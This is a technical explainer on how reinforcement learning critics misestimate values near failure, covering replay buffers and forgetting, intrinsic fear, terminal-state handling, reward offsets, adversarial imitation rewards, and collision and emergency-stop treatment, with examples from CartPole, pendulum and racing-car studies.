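Real networks don't average over a fixed window. A larger network or longer training can fit a steeper drop, and some inputs separate the two sides of the drop better than others. The example shows the direction of the error under each mix of data, but the size of the error in a real network has to be measured.

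A network's estimates also lack the upper limit that a table's estimates have. Matheron, Perrin and Sigaud (2019), in *The Problem with DDPG*, note that raising the estimate for one input can raise it for others, including the input with the highest estimate. They trained a critic on a task with no rewards and no endings, and its largest estimate still fluctuated before settling. If bootstrapping feeds such increases back into the targets, estimates can exceed any value the task allows. This may explain the error of 1,459 that Wagenbach and Sabatelli measured on CartPole.

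Designers can restore the ceiling on value estimates by limiting the network's output. *NFQ2.0* (Lange, Hafner and Riedmiller, 2025) trains a controller for a physical cart and pole, using a network whose last layer outputs only numbers between 0 and 1. As in a table, though, this ceiling does little to prevent overestimation near failure.

### Critics at sharp edges

Several studies from 2026 examine critics where the true value changes abruptly. None uses a survival reward, so they can't show how large the error is on a task like CartPole.

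*CACTO-BIC* (Alboni, Crestaz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example similar to the one above. A system moves along a line to minimise a cost that has two local minima. A standard optimiser reaches one or the other depending on where it starts, so the total cost jumps at the boundary between the two starting regions. The trained critic smoothed out this jump, estimating costs that were too high on the lower-cost side and too low on the higher-cost side.

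Alboni and colleagues then used the error by training a second network to predict where the critic was unreliable and starting new trials there. This gave comparable results with 30 to 40 per cent of the optimisation runs. In their task, a smooth slope across the boundary can guide the system from the worse side to the better one. A pole that is bound to fall can't be recovered, so the same slope near a fall only makes the danger harder to detect.

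*Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) studies a problem closer to survival, although its values are not sums of rewards. They mark the states from which a simulated drone approaching a gate can avoid a collision. A network built from sine functions produced ripples in the learned values and failed to match the true value near the gate. The paper's own method, which can use more ordinary networks, reproduced the safety boundary without the ripples. The evidence consists of maps of the learned values, and the two methods differ in more than the type of network.

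Critics can also underestimate values near a threshold. Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald (2026), in *Zero Collapse*, trained an agent to bid in a series of five auctions against a rival who always bids 5. In a state with two decisions left, simulated returns were about 10 for bids just below 5 and about 15 for bids just above 5. The critic valued these bids at about 0 and −5, so it greatly underestimated both and ranked losing bids above winning ones. Smoothing cannot explain this error, because the critic's values still changed abruptly at the threshold, but fell where they should have risen. The measurement comes from one moment in one training run, close to the point where that run's performance collapsed.

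*Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) describes a more general loss of contrast in critics trained with PPO, a widely used algorithm that trains a policy and a critic together. On reasoning problems for language models and on a small artificial task, the critics gave states from the same attempt values that were too similar. The authors checked these values by restarting many times from the same state and counting how often the policy succeeded. They attribute the similarity partly to the reward, which comes only at the end, so every state in an attempt has the same target. Under a survival reward, the observed return falls with every step towards failure, so this explanation applies only partly.

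None of the four studies establishes how much a critic overestimates the value of near-failure states under a survival reward. But they show that the error can be positive or negative, which is consistent with the table above.

### How falls disappear from the training data

DQN keeps recent steps in a *replay buffer* and trains on random samples from it. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, the buffer usually holds the last N steps, each equally likely to be sampled. Random sampling keeps DQN from training on a run of similar consecutive steps and from concentrating on one part of the game.

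The better the agent performs, the fewer falls the buffer holds. With a buffer of one million steps and training batches of 32, an agent that falls every 20 steps has 50,000 falls in its buffer and an average of 1.6 in each batch. If it falls every 10,000 steps, the buffer holds 100 falls, and only about one batch in 300 contains one. After a million steps without a fall, the buffer holds none. As the agent improves, it therefore moves from the "equally often" column of the table towards the last column and then past it.

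*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) describes how an agent can repeatedly learn to avoid falls and then forget. While its data contain many falls, the agent learns a policy that avoids them. That policy produces data with almost no falls, and further training on these data changes the shared weights, with nothing to keep the estimates for dangerous states low. This loss of old learning through training on new data is called *catastrophic forgetting*. Eventually the policy enters the dangerous states again, the agent falls, and the new falls restart the cycle.

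Lipton and colleagues argue that a buffer with no size limit would not solve the problem, because falls would make up a smaller and smaller share of it. They also argue that a large penalty for falling would not help for long, since its effect fades once the recorded falls have left the buffer.

Lipton and colleagues' account explains why the estimates change, but not why they should rise. Under a survival reward, nearly all the remaining targets are close to 100, so a network that estimates the values of doomed states from neighbouring states will probably raise them. They report how often the agent failed and how much reward it earned, but not its value estimates, so the upward drift is an inference from the agent's behaviour.

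Adventure Seeker is a small task built to show the cycle. A player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1. On each turn, the player gets a reward equal to the current position, then moves 0.01 to the left or right, with random noise of about the same size. The reward is therefore larger on the higher ground to the right. Going past either end is fatal. The best policy is to move right when the player is below a certain position and left when the player is above it. A DQN quickly found a nearly optimal policy, but as training continued it switched back and forth between that policy and always going right. From the middle of the hill, always going right leads over the edge in about 50 turns. The rate of deaths per turn settled at a constant level, even with more training.

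The reward in Adventure Seeker rises towards the fatal edge, so it is not a survival reward. A network that has forgotten the edge and continues the trend will rate the most dangerous positions highest. CartPole is a better test because every step gives the same reward. There too, the DQN ended up failing at a constant rate. An earlier version of the paper, *Combating Deep Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Kumar and colleagues, 2016), reports that a typical run had 4,000 to 5,000 failures.

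A constant failure rate could come from forgetting or from random exploration. *Trial without Error* (2017) tested the two explanations in Pong. A blocking system stopped the agent's catastrophic actions, but the agent kept attempting them. Removing the randomness from its choices did not reduce the attempts, but setting the learning rate to zero did. In an ordinary agent that had already mastered the game, the probability of the catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and 0.3. These agents trained without a replay buffer, so continued training can bring back old mistakes even without one. The study tracked action probabilities rather than values.

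Lipton and colleagues also tested whether the problem came from learning about one policy with data from another, by running DQN with the averaging SARSA target instead of the maximum. The problem persisted on both Adventure Seeker and CartPole. This is only weak evidence against maximisation bias as the main cause, because the two targets are close when the policy is nearly greedy.

The replay buffer affects how soon an agent forgets an earlier skill. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents learned one kind of parking for 500,000 steps and then switched to another. PPO, which has no long-term buffer, lost the first skill soon after the switch, while an algorithm with a buffer of one million steps kept it until about step 1.25 million. If every step entered the buffer, about a quarter of its contents still came from the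 first task when the skill began to fade.

*Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting with Physics-Indexed Specialist Memory* (2026) measured forgetting on CartPole, using a series of versions with different physics. After finishing their training on a version called Earth, the agents went back to the previous one, Jupiter. DQN's average return there had dropped from 404 to 75, and PPO's from 498 to 22. Yet all the agents did as well as before on Mars, the first version. A network does not always lose its oldest skills first, and some survive because they still work under the new conditions or resemble what the agent does there. This forgetting followed a change in the task, whereas in Lipton and colleagues' cycle the task stays the same and the data changes because the agent improves.

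When failures are frequent and carry a large penalty, a network's smoothing can instead make values too low. In *Reinforcement Learning in Super Mario Bros* (2026), a DQN received 0.5 points per step for moving in the right direction and −50 for dying. Deaths filled its replay buffer of 50,000 steps, and it won only 10.6 per cent of its games. Adding rewards along the way raised this to 93.4 per cent. In a third version, which also rewarded killing enemies, the agent avoided them and collected less of that reward than agents that stored values in tables. *Reinforcement Learning in Super Mario Bros* attributes this to the network spreading the large penalty for collisions to situations where attacking was worthwhile.

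### Keeping old falls in memory

A larger buffer keeps falls for longer, and one that is too small clearly harms learning. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Complex Synapses* (2018), standard agents with small buffers never reached stable performance on CartPole. But a larger buffer also keeps steps from older, worse policies if the rate of training stays fixed. *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* (2020) varied buffer size and policy age separately and found that agents generally did better with more stored steps and with steps from more recent policies. When a larger buffer also brought in older policies, the benefit varied from case to case.

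Continued exploration would keep adding recent falls to the data. The study of complex synapses tested this on CartPole by setting a minimum share of random actions, but none of the minimums it tried gave good, stable performance. It proposed instead giving each network weight a slower-changing memory of its past values. With this design, an agent trained only on its latest steps reached stable performance.

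Another option is to sample stored falls more often. Lipton and colleagues tried methods that favour catastrophic states during training and found no improvement over the ordinary DQN, although they give no figures. This result is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the forgetting account, in which replaying the forgotten examples should help. One possible reason is that the examples came too late in each fall. The last step before a fall has a correct target of 0, but the agent has to act many steps earlier to avoid falling. The correction can reach that earlier decision only through the estimates for the states in between, which are also rare in the buffer and subject to smoothing.

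Balancing whole episodes might avoid this difficulty. *Rearrangement with Nonprehensile Manipulation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that a robot learned to push objects into place more effectively when its stored experience came equally from successful and failed attempts. The method adjusts the probability of storing a step whenever either kind of experience becomes too rare. Successes were rare in that task, so the result does not show that the method preserves rare falls. Replay memory also can't correct a faulty training rule, such as the one Li and colleagues analyse, which gives too much weight to short recordings that end in failure.

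### A learned penalty for danger

Lipton and colleagues' own remedy, *intrinsic fear*, adds a second network that predicts the probability of failure within a set number of steps, the *fear radius*. After each failure, the agent stores the states within the radius in a danger buffer and earlier states in a safe buffer. The fear network trains on equal numbers from both, however rare failures become. Because failures are infrequent, the agent can keep all the danger states.

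The prediction for the next state, F(s′), then lowers the DQN's target:

target = r + max Q(s′, a′) − λ · F(s′)

The constant λ sets the size of the penalty, and a step that ends in failure has the target r − λ. The formula in the paper leaves out the discount factor, although the paper's ordinary DQN target includes it. In Adventure Seeker, λ was 40, so a predicted danger of 0.5 lowered the target by 20 points. In the last column of the smoothing table, the correct and wrong pushes differ by only one point. A 20-point penalty on the wrong push would restore a clear difference.

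The fear radius mattered a great deal. On CartPole, the researchers first tried a short one. Some runs lasted millions of steps with only a few hundred failures, while others failed far more often. In the bad runs, the fear network gave high predictions for exactly the last five moves before a failure, when it was too late to save the pole. In the good runs, it often gave predictions between 0.1 and 0.5, which distinguished slightly dangerous states from hopeless ones. The researchers then chose a radius of 20 and increased the penalty gradually over a million steps.

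With these settings, agents with intrinsic fear did far better than the plain DQN on both small tasks. In Adventure Seeker, all of them stopped dying within 14 runs. The researchers also tested three Atari games, with a radius of 5 and λ = 0.5, and treated every lost life as a failure:

| Game | Effect of adding intrinsic fear to DQN |
|---|---|
| Seaquest | More reward, about as many lost lives |
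| Asteroids | More reward, fewer lost lives |
| Freeway | Learned to score, while the plain DQN earned nothing in a few thousand episodes |

The Atari games reward points rather than survival. The Freeway result is also weak evidence about forgetting, because the plain DQN never found a reward and so never had a good policy to forget. The penalty helped there by guiding the agent from the start.

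A penalty changes the task, so it may also change which policy is best. Lipton and colleagues bound the resulting loss in reward when rewards are between 0 and 1. If the original optimal policy is in the danger zone with probability at most ε, then the best policy for the penalised task has an average reward per step, before penalties, at most λε below that of the original policy. This is because penalties lower the original policy's average by at most λε. The best policy for the penalised task does at least as well with penalties included, and removing its penalties can only raise its average.

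With γ = 0.99, a loss of λε in average reward equals 100λε points on the 100-point value scale. For λ = 40 and an optimal policy that is in danger on one step in a thousand, the limit on the loss is 4 points. If the policy is in danger on one step in 40, the limit is 100 points, the whole scale, so it guarantees nothing. CartPole suits the method because a good controller keeps the pole away from the edge. On the narrow beam, every state is in the danger zone because one wrong step is always fatal, so the limit is useless.

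The limit applies to the best policy under the penalty, which a DQN may never find. A second theorem covers errors in the fear network and shows that the resulting loss shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of training examples. Its proof contains a factor of 3,200, multiplied by λ and by a measure of the network's flexibility. With modest values of 1 and 100 for these, the guarantee is useful only with more than 320,000 examples.

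Training on equal numbers of safe and dangerous states also inflates the predictions. Suppose 1 per cent of all states belong to the danger class, and a certain kind of state leads to failure 10 per cent of the time. After balancing, a perfectly trained fear network predicts a danger of about 92 per cent for that kind of state. The penalty therefore makes the agent more cautious than the true risk justifies, and the DQN's values no longer estimate expected survival, though they can still guide good decisions.

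### Replacing the reward with a risk score

Moazami and Doerschuk remove the value estimate altogether. Their agent trains one network per action to predict the next state, and another network to score how dangerous a state is. At each step, it takes the action whose predicted next state has the lowest danger score.

The danger score, γ raised to the number of steps before termination, applies only to a fixed number of steps at the end of each failed episode. Earlier states count as completely safe. All states start out as safe, so the agent is optimistic about anything it has not tried. After each failure, the danger network trains on the final steps of that episode and an equal number of randomly chosen safe ones. The paper gives an update rule that moves every score towards 1, which does not match the graded scores in its pseudo-code.

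This design completely removes the error caused by inflated estimates of later states, because it computes training scores by counting the steps to a recorded failure. The danger network still smooths, however, and its training scores have a jump of their own. With γ = 0.99 and a window of 20 steps, the score is 0.82 at the start of the window and 0 one step earlier. The designer chooses where that jump lies, and it may not be where the pole becomes unrecoverable.

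On CartPole, Moazami and Doerschuk's learning curves show a higher and steadier average reward after far fewer steps than standard versions of PPO and DQN, but they give no figures for the difference. Part of the advantage may come from predicting the next state, which the other methods do not do. The paper has no test that separates this effect from that of the danger score. The paper's maps of the learned scores are lopsided, although the task is symmetrical. Moazami and Doerschuk conclude that the agent learned to balance the pole without seeing every kind of dangerous state. The unseen states may still have scores that are much too low, which does no harm as long as the agent avoids them.

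In the published pseudo-code, the danger network trains only when an episode ends in failure. A long run of success therefore leaves its scores unchanged, whereas a DQN keeps training on safe steps. That should protect the agent from the slow drift in Lipton and colleagues' cycle. But the dangerous examples in each update all come from the latest failure, so a series of falls to the left could still erase what the network had learned about falls to the right. Moazami and Doerschuk did not test for this.

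## What happens when the learner mishandles the end of an episode?

A fall corrects the estimates only if the program records it as a termination. The target is wrong if the program treats a fall as an ordinary step or a time limit as a fall.

### The last update, written out

When the program records the fall correctly, the target for the fatal action is its exact value:

target = r = 0

If the program treats the fall as an ordinary step, the target becomes

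target = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) = 0 + 0.99 · max Q(fallen pole, a′)

The agent never acts from the fallen position, so nothing corrects the estimate of that position's value. In a table, the estimate stays at its starting value. A starting value of zero happens to give the correct target, but a starting value of 100 gives a target of 99, however many times the agent falls.

In a neural network, training on other states also changes the estimate for the fallen pole. As a crude model, suppose the fallen pole always gets the same estimate as the state just before it. The target for the fatal action is then 0.99 times that action's current estimate. At a learning rate of 0.1, halving the estimate takes about 690 falls, compared with seven when the program treats the fall as terminal.

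Ignoring the end of an episode is a worse mistake in default CartPole, because the failing step also earns a reward of 1. Every recorded reward is then 1, and every step seems to lead to another. An estimate of 100 for every state and action satisfies all the updates, so the data contain no information about falling.

A similar error arises when a simulator restarts automatically and the program stores the first state of the new episode as the next state. The fall then seems to lead straight to an upright pole worth 100. In the last recoverable state, the wrong push appears to be worth 99.1 instead of 9.6. The correct push is worth 100, so the gap between the two shrinks from about 90 points to less than one.

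The opposite mistake is to treat a time limit as a failure. Suppose the pole is upright and under perfect control when CartPole stops at step 500. The correct target is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100, but a program that leaves out future rewards uses a target of 1.

| End of the episode | Treatment | Target | Correct target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall | No future value | 0 | 0 |
| Fall | Ordinary step, fallen pole estimated at 50 | 49.5 | 0 |
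| Time limit, pole upright | No future value | 1 | 100 |
| Time limit, pole upright | Value of the last state included | 100 | 100 |

A learner that counts no reward after a time limit underestimates the value of safe states. If one visit in 500 to a safe state ends at the limit, and the state does not include the time, its estimate settles at 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.998), or about 83.5. Estimates for doomed states fall very little because episodes rarely reach the limit from them. The error does not make near-failure states look too good by the standard used here, but it narrows the gap between the two pushes in the last recoverable state from 90 points to 74.

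A time limit can also be a real part of the task, as in a contest that lasts exactly 500 steps. A target of 1 on the last step is then correct, but the state must include the time remaining. Otherwise the same upright pole would need a value of 99.3 at the start and 1 at the end.

### Paying for survival or charging for failure

Multiplying the rewards of CartPole's penalty option by 100 puts them on the same scale as the survival reward. The agent then gets 0 for each step it survives and −1/(1 − γ), or −100, for the step on which it fails. All values are exactly 100 lower than under the survival reward, so the optimal policy stays the same.

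The penalty for failure has to be this large because an agent that fails loses every later reward. Subtracting 1 from the reward at every step changes each survived step's reward from 1 to 0, and the reward at the failing step and every later step from 0 to −1. The discounted sum of those −1s is −100.

The updates match as well. If every estimate in the penalty version is 100 lower than in the survival version, a survived step gives the target

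0 + 0.99 · (max Q − 100) = (1 + 0.99 · max Q) − 100

and a fall gives −100 instead of 0. Two tables that start 100 apart and receive the same experience therefore stay exactly 100 apart. In practice, however, most programs start both versions at zero, and the starting errors are then very different:

| State or action | Survival reward: true value | Starting error | Penalty of 100: true value | Starting error |
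|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe state | 100 | −100 | 0 | 0 |
| Doomed, 10 survived steps left | 9.6 | −9.6 | −90.4 | +90.4 |
| Action that fails at once | 0 | 0 | −100 | +100 |

Starting the value estimates at zero with the penalty reward is equivalent to starting them at 100 with the survival reward, and the agent needs just as many falls to correct them. Starting them at zero with the survival reward instead makes an untried action look worse than any action that has already earned a reward, so the agent may settle for the first one that keeps it upright for a while.

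If the learner cuts off the future at a time limit, the survival reward makes the time limit look like a fall. With a penalty, the target is instead 0, as if the pole could no longer fall. This target is correct for a safe state, but it can be almost 100 points too high if the pole is already falling when time runs out.

### Zero as a judgement about failure

Kobayashi (2023), in *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward*, argues that zero is not a neutral value for what follows the end of an episode. If all rewards are positive, every state the agent can continue from has a positive value, so zero makes the end look bad by comparison. If all rewards are negative, those states have negative values and zero makes the end look good. An agent that loses 1 on every step will learn to fall, because its return is −1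 if it falls at once and −100 if it never falls.

Kobayashi calls these effects underestimation and overestimation because he compares zero with the value if the task had continued. By the standard used here, neither is an error. If nothing follows a fall, zero is exactly right, and an agent that falls on purpose to escape a negative reward has learned the correct values of a badly designed task. His argument is still useful because it shows that whether an agent avoids or seeks failure depends on the sign of its ordinary rewards, which a designer may have chosen for other reasons.

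He proposes a correction that makes an ending unattractive whatever the sign. It assumes that the agent slides gradually into an *absorbing state*, which it never leaves and which pays the same reward forever. A share 1 − ζ of the final transition gets there immediately, and the rest takes one more step. Putting this assumption into the Bellman equation gives the target

target = r + γ · V(s′) − U, where U = κ · [r − (1 − γ) · V(s′)]

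Here V(s′) is the estimate for the state in which the episode ended, and κ is a positive number that depends on ζ and γ. The first two terms are the target for an ordinary step, so U is the adjustment for the ending.

U can be negative, which would make failure look better than an ordinary step. Kobayashi therefore replaces it with a larger quantity that cannot be negative. This quantity is the sum of two gaps, multiplied by a fixed coefficient that is about 0.124 at γ = 0.99 with his default setting. One gap is between the estimates before and after the final step, and the other is between the estimate before that step and r/(1 − γ), the value of receiving the last reward forever. Each gap is also multiplied by γ when it has one sign but not the other. If the episode ends in a steady state, both gaps and the adjustment fall to zero. The program then treats the ending almost as an ordinary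 step, which is appropriate when time runs out on a balanced pole.

Two calculated examples show what the correction does:

| Situation on the failing step | Zero after the end | Ending ignored | Kobayashi's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival reward: the fall pays 0, estimates of 20 before it and 10 after it | 0 | 9.9 | 6.2 |
| Reward of −1 per step: the fall pays −1, estimates of −50 before and after it | −1 | −50.5 | −56.7 |

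With negative rewards, the correction makes falling slightly worse than carrying on, which removes the incentive to fall. With a survival reward, the corrected target is lower than the target the learner would use if it ignored the ending, but still higher than the correct value of 0. The "intentional underestimation" in the title means a value lower than that of an ordinary step, so in a survival task the method can still overestimate the value of a fatal action.

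### The pendulum results

Kobayashi tested the three treatments on a double pendulum that a moving cart has to keep upright, in two physics simulators, MuJoCo and PyBullet. The original reward is positive, with a maximum of 10 per step. He subtracted 10 from every reward to make the negative version. One learner was based on PPO and the other on soft actor-critic (SAC), which learns from replayed experience and gives the agent a bonus for varying its actions. He trained each combination for 2,000 episodes with 12 random seeds. The table shows average returns, apparently on the original scale, since they are positive even for the negative version.

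| Learner and treatment | MuJoCo, positive | MuJoCo, negative | PyBullet, positive | PyBullet, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-based, zero | 5,501 | 36 | 8,341 | 141 |
| PPO-based, ignored | 1,031 | 61 | 1,916 | 1,117 |
| PPO-based, corrected | 8,003 | 6,020 | 5,976 | 6,630 |
| SAC-based, zero | 8,662 | 36 | 7,458 | 140 |
| SAC-based, ignored | 9,357 | 6,443 | 6,666 | 6,256 |
| SAC-based, corrected | 9,358 | 8,132 | 9,043 | 9,125 |

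The result is clearest for zero with negative rewards. Both learners failed in both simulators, with a standard deviation across seeds of at most 3.5. A return of 36 equals about four steps at the maximum reward, so the agents had consistently learned to end the episode almost immediately.

Ignoring the ending ruined the PPO-based learner with either sign of reward but worked reasonably well for the SAC-based one. Kobayashi points out that the PPO-based learner uses the value after termination directly when it improves its policy, so an error there immediately affects which actions it chooses. The SAC-based learner improves its policy with the current value only. It also takes the lower of two critics' estimates, which may have limited how much value from beyond the fall spread to earlier states. Kobayashi did not report the estimates, so readers cannot tell from the scores how much value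 spread this way.

With positive rewards, the case closest to a survival reward, zero worked fairly well for both learners. The correction did better in three of the four comparisons and worse in the other. Most of the successful combinations had standard deviations above 2,000, so the smaller differences mean little. Part of the correction's advantage may also come from time limits. The simulations treated running out of time as a termination, so zero would have penalised agents that were still balancing at the end, a penalty the correction largely avoids.

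The same explanation may apply to a second task, in which a robot arm reaches for a target. With positive rewards in MuJoCo, the SAC-based learner scored −15.2 when it set the value of an ending to zero and −6.1 when it ignored endings. Kobayashi suggests that the agent kept exploring after reaching the target because the zero value made even a successful ending look poor.

He also trained a physical robot, a chain of five motorised joints that hangs from a bar and has to swing in sync. Its reward was always negative, and an episode ended in failure if a motor drew more than 1 ampere. This time, he did not treat the time limit as a termination. In three trials per treatment with the SAC-based learner, agents using zero learned to trigger the failure as quickly as possible. Agents that ignored the ending kept overloading the motors, because the reward did not include the current and nothing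 else indicated a failure. Only the corrected agents learned to swing. A learner that ignores endings can therefore do well in simulation and still fail on a task where the ending is the only sign of danger.

A journal version, Kobayashi (2025), appeared in *Results in Control and Optimization*; the figures above are from the 2023 version.

### Subtracting a constant from every reward

Kobayashi, citing the theory of reward shaping, writes that the offsets he used should leave the optimal policy unchanged. That is true if every episode has the same length or the task never ends, but not if the agent can affect how long an episode lasts.

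Suppose a designer subtracts c from the reward at every step, including the failing one. Never falling is then worth 100 · (1 − c), and falling at once is worth −c. Falling at once is better when c exceeds 1/γ, or about 1.01. With c = 2, for example, the return is −100 for balancing forever and −2 for falling at once.

The offset is harmless only if it also applies to the steps that would have followed the fall. The penalty of 100 does this for c = 1. For c = 2, the penalty would have to be 200, and balancing, at −100, would again be better by 100 points. The pendulum's negative version had no such penalty. Every step with less than the maximum reward lowered the agent's return, and a fall ended those losses. Falling early may well have been the best policy for the altered task, so the failure of zero there was probably not a learning error.

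Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction in *Reward Centering*. In a task that never ends, adding a constant c to every reward shifts all values by c/(1 − γ) and leaves the best policy unchanged, but it can still affect learning. They added constants between −8 and 8 to the rewards in a problem about admitting jobs to a set of servers, and the speed of ordinary Q-learning varied greatly with the constant. A table or network that starts near zero has to learn the shift before small differences between actions become visible.

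Their remedy, *reward centering*, estimates the average reward and subtracts it from every reward. In the server problem at γ = 0.99, the highest action values in the states the agent visited late in training averaged about 268 in magnitude without centering and 0.42 with it. But Naik and colleagues warn against applying the method directly to tasks with episodes. In their example, an agent loses 1 on every step until it reaches a goal. Centering turns all its rewards into zero, so wandering forever becomes as good as walking straight to the goal.

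Under a survival reward, centering would change the scale of the values but would not reverse the agent's preference, because the average reward can never exceed 1. An agent that falls every 20 steps earns 0.95 per step on average, so centering would reduce the gap between never falling and falling at once from 100 points to about 6. As the agent improved and the average approached 1, the gap would shrink toward 1 point, so estimates from earlier in training would be on the wrong scale.

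### Imitation learning with a learned reward

In imitation learning, the agent learns from recordings of an expert instead of a hand-written reward. One common method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), trains a second network, the *discriminator*, to estimate the probability D that a step came from the expert. The agent's reward for a step increases with D. Some programs use −log(1 − D), which is always positive, and others use log D, which is always negative.

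Either formula ranks individual steps in the same order, but they give opposite incentives when an episode can end. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, work this out for an ideal discriminator that pays R for an expert action and nothing for any other. The expert reaches a goal in p steps. An imitator can copy all but the last step and then alternate between wrong and right actions without ever finishing. It gives up the last reward, worth γ^(p−1) · R, and gains an endless series worth γ^p · R / (1 − γ²). The detour pays whenever

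γ ≥ 1 − γ²

which holds for any discount factor above about 0.618. At γ = 0.99, the endless series is worth about 50 times the reward it replaces.

They tested the formulas in five small grid worlds. Two end only when the agent completes the task. The other three can also end in failure, for example when the agent touches lava or opens the wrong door. The table gives success rates over three seeds with 20 attempts each. In the constant-reward row, the agent received the same negative number on every step and learned nothing from the expert.

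| Reward | Empty room | Door and key | Go to the red door | Red door, then blue | Lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Negative | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Constant negative | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| Learned value for the end | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| Positive or negative | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

With a constant negative reward, the agent solved the empty room every time, because reaching the goal was the only way to stop the losses. The reward carries no information about the task, so a high score can result from its sign alone. In a survival task, a constant positive reward would have the same effect, and an agent could stay upright for hundreds of steps without learning anything from the expert.

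The fourth row uses Discriminator-Actor-Critic (Kostrikov and colleagues, 2019), which adds an absorbing state after the end of each episode and learns a reward for it, so the end is no longer worth zero by default. Jena and colleagues point out that a goal and a failure then lead to the same absorbing state. If that state's learned value is high, an agent can collect the value by opening the wrong door. Jena and colleagues tested their own version of the method, which learns only from its latest experience, so the low scores may not apply to the original.

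Their own proposal, in the last row, is log D − log(1 − D), which is positive for steps that look like the expert's and negative for others. With an ideal discriminator, the agent no longer gains by looping, because each wrong action cancels part of the reward from the right ones. This argument assumes that the loop contains wrong actions. If an agent could repeat expert-like steps indefinitely, its rewards would stay positive, and ending the episode for a value of zero would again be unattractive.

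*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes a test for this bias with only three states. The agent can move back and forth between two of them until time runs out, or move to the third and end the episode. Every step gives a reward of 1 in the first version, so the agent should keep going, and −1 in the second, so it should stop. Two widely used implementations of GAIL matched the expert in the first version and did worse than random in the second. A third implementation did the reverse. Whether the agent tried to survive therefore depended on the implementation, and a benchmark with only one kind of task would have made some implementations look much better than they were.

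Zero is the correct value for a fall under a survival reward, because a designer who gives a reward of 1 for each survived step has also decided that no reward follows failure. Freire and colleagues call it incorrect to assign zero to the end of an episode in imitation learning, where a discriminator supplies the rewards. Those rewards are only meant to distinguish steps from one another, so their distance from zero does not indicate what an ending is worth.

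### Collisions and emergency stops

Designers also end episodes early to make training easier. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (Hämäläinen, Toikka and colleagues, 2019) describes early termination as a common practice that simplifies the search for good movements. But when the machine could have carried on, ending the episode changes the task that the values describe.

After a collision in *ReBound*, the racing car can usually drive on within a few seconds, once a separate controller has backed it away from the wall. An update that treats the collision as terminal leaves out the reward the car would receive after recovering. *ReBound* calls this loss the *hidden collision penalty* because it does not appear in the reward itself. The penalty is largest when recovery is fast, because the omitted driving would have begun sooner.

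Suppose a car collides and takes 38 steps to recover, the average in one of the paper's simulations. It earns no reward during recovery, then reaches a safe state worth 100. With a discount factor of 0.99, the action that causes the collision is worth 0.99^39 × 100, or about 68. Treating the collision as terminal gives the action a value of 0, which would be correct for a pole that stays down but is about 68 points too low for this car. Treating recovery as if it took no time gives 99, which is about 31 points too high.

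*ReBound* uses the actual recovery time to discount the later value and adds reward centering, which is legitimate here because driving never ends. The reward is the car's speed minus a penalty for collisions. In simulation, five training runs on each of three tracks gave these average returns and collision rates, with each test episode stopping at the first collision:

| Treatment of a collision | Small track | Moscow | Oschersleben |
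|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal | 52.9 (70%) | 136.3 (87%) | 161.9 (73%) |
| Instant recovery | 11.1 (100%) | 84.5 (100%) | 52.7 (100%) |
| Actual recovery time | 47.4 (50%) | 130.6 (97%) | 83.9 (93%) |
| Actual recovery time and centering | 139.7 (3%) | 234.8 (30%) | 220.7 (33%) |

The agents that treated recovery as instant crashed in every test, as one would expect if a crash lowers the return by little more than its explicit penalty. Using the actual recovery time describes the task more accurately, but it was no better than treating collisions as terminal until centering removed the large common part of the values. With SAC as the base algorithm, the full method improved the return on two tracks but lowered it from 256.5 to 186.8 on the third. On a real one-tenth-scale car, it reached an average return of 68.3, against 3.9 for the terminal version, but each result comes from a single training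 run.

The paper also compares the critics' estimates with the returns that followed. Returns under the terminal rule dropped almost to zero just before a collision, but the terminal critic's estimates stayed flatter. This looks like overestimation near failure even with a correctly handled ending. Part of the flatness may come from the comparison, which groups states by how soon a collision happened. A state with an even chance of escape should have a moderately high estimate, but the comparison places it close to a collision only in the attempts that crashed soon afterwards.

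*ReBound* gives firmer evidence in a further test, which varied the recovery time in the recorded data, retrained small networks and measured how much of the value after recovery they assigned to the action that caused the collision. With 30 recovery steps, the correct share is 0.99^30, or 74 per cent, and the networks assigned 80 per cent. With 640 steps, the correct share is 0.2 per cent, but the networks still assigned 31 per cent. At a discount factor of 0.99, a 640-step recovery is practically a permanent failure. The networks therefore greatly overvalued the fatal action even though their targets included the correct delay, probably because they smoothed over the difference between hitting the wall and narrowly missing it.

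Human supervisors cause a related problem when they stop a robot before it does damage. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) start with a policy that is already somewhat capable at the task and adjust it with a penalty of 1 for each emergency stop. In one test on a simulated lunar lander, they removed the penalty but still marked every stop as terminal. The policy should have stayed the same, but it learned to avoid stops and its success rate fell sharply.

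The zero penalty did not make a stop free. Their training objective also includes terms for varied actions and for staying close to the original policy, and an agent whose episode has ended can no longer collect them. Pronovost and colleagues therefore treat a stop as a truncation. With e equal to 1 if a stop occurred and 0 otherwise, and no other reward, their target is

target = −e + γ · V(s′)

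so a stop costs 1 point rather than the whole future. This fits their purpose, since the supervisor's decision to press the button does not change how the lander moves. The supervisors in these experiments were themselves trained programs, not people.

Under a survival reward, the same target could be too high. If a supervisor stops a robot that is about to fall, the correct value of s′ may be close to zero, but the stop prevents the fall that would have corrected the agent's estimate. Unless the recording continues after the stop, the agent has no experience from s′, so its estimate depends on nearby states. If those are mostly safe, the network may estimate s′ at 90, and the action that led to the stop gets a target of about 88.

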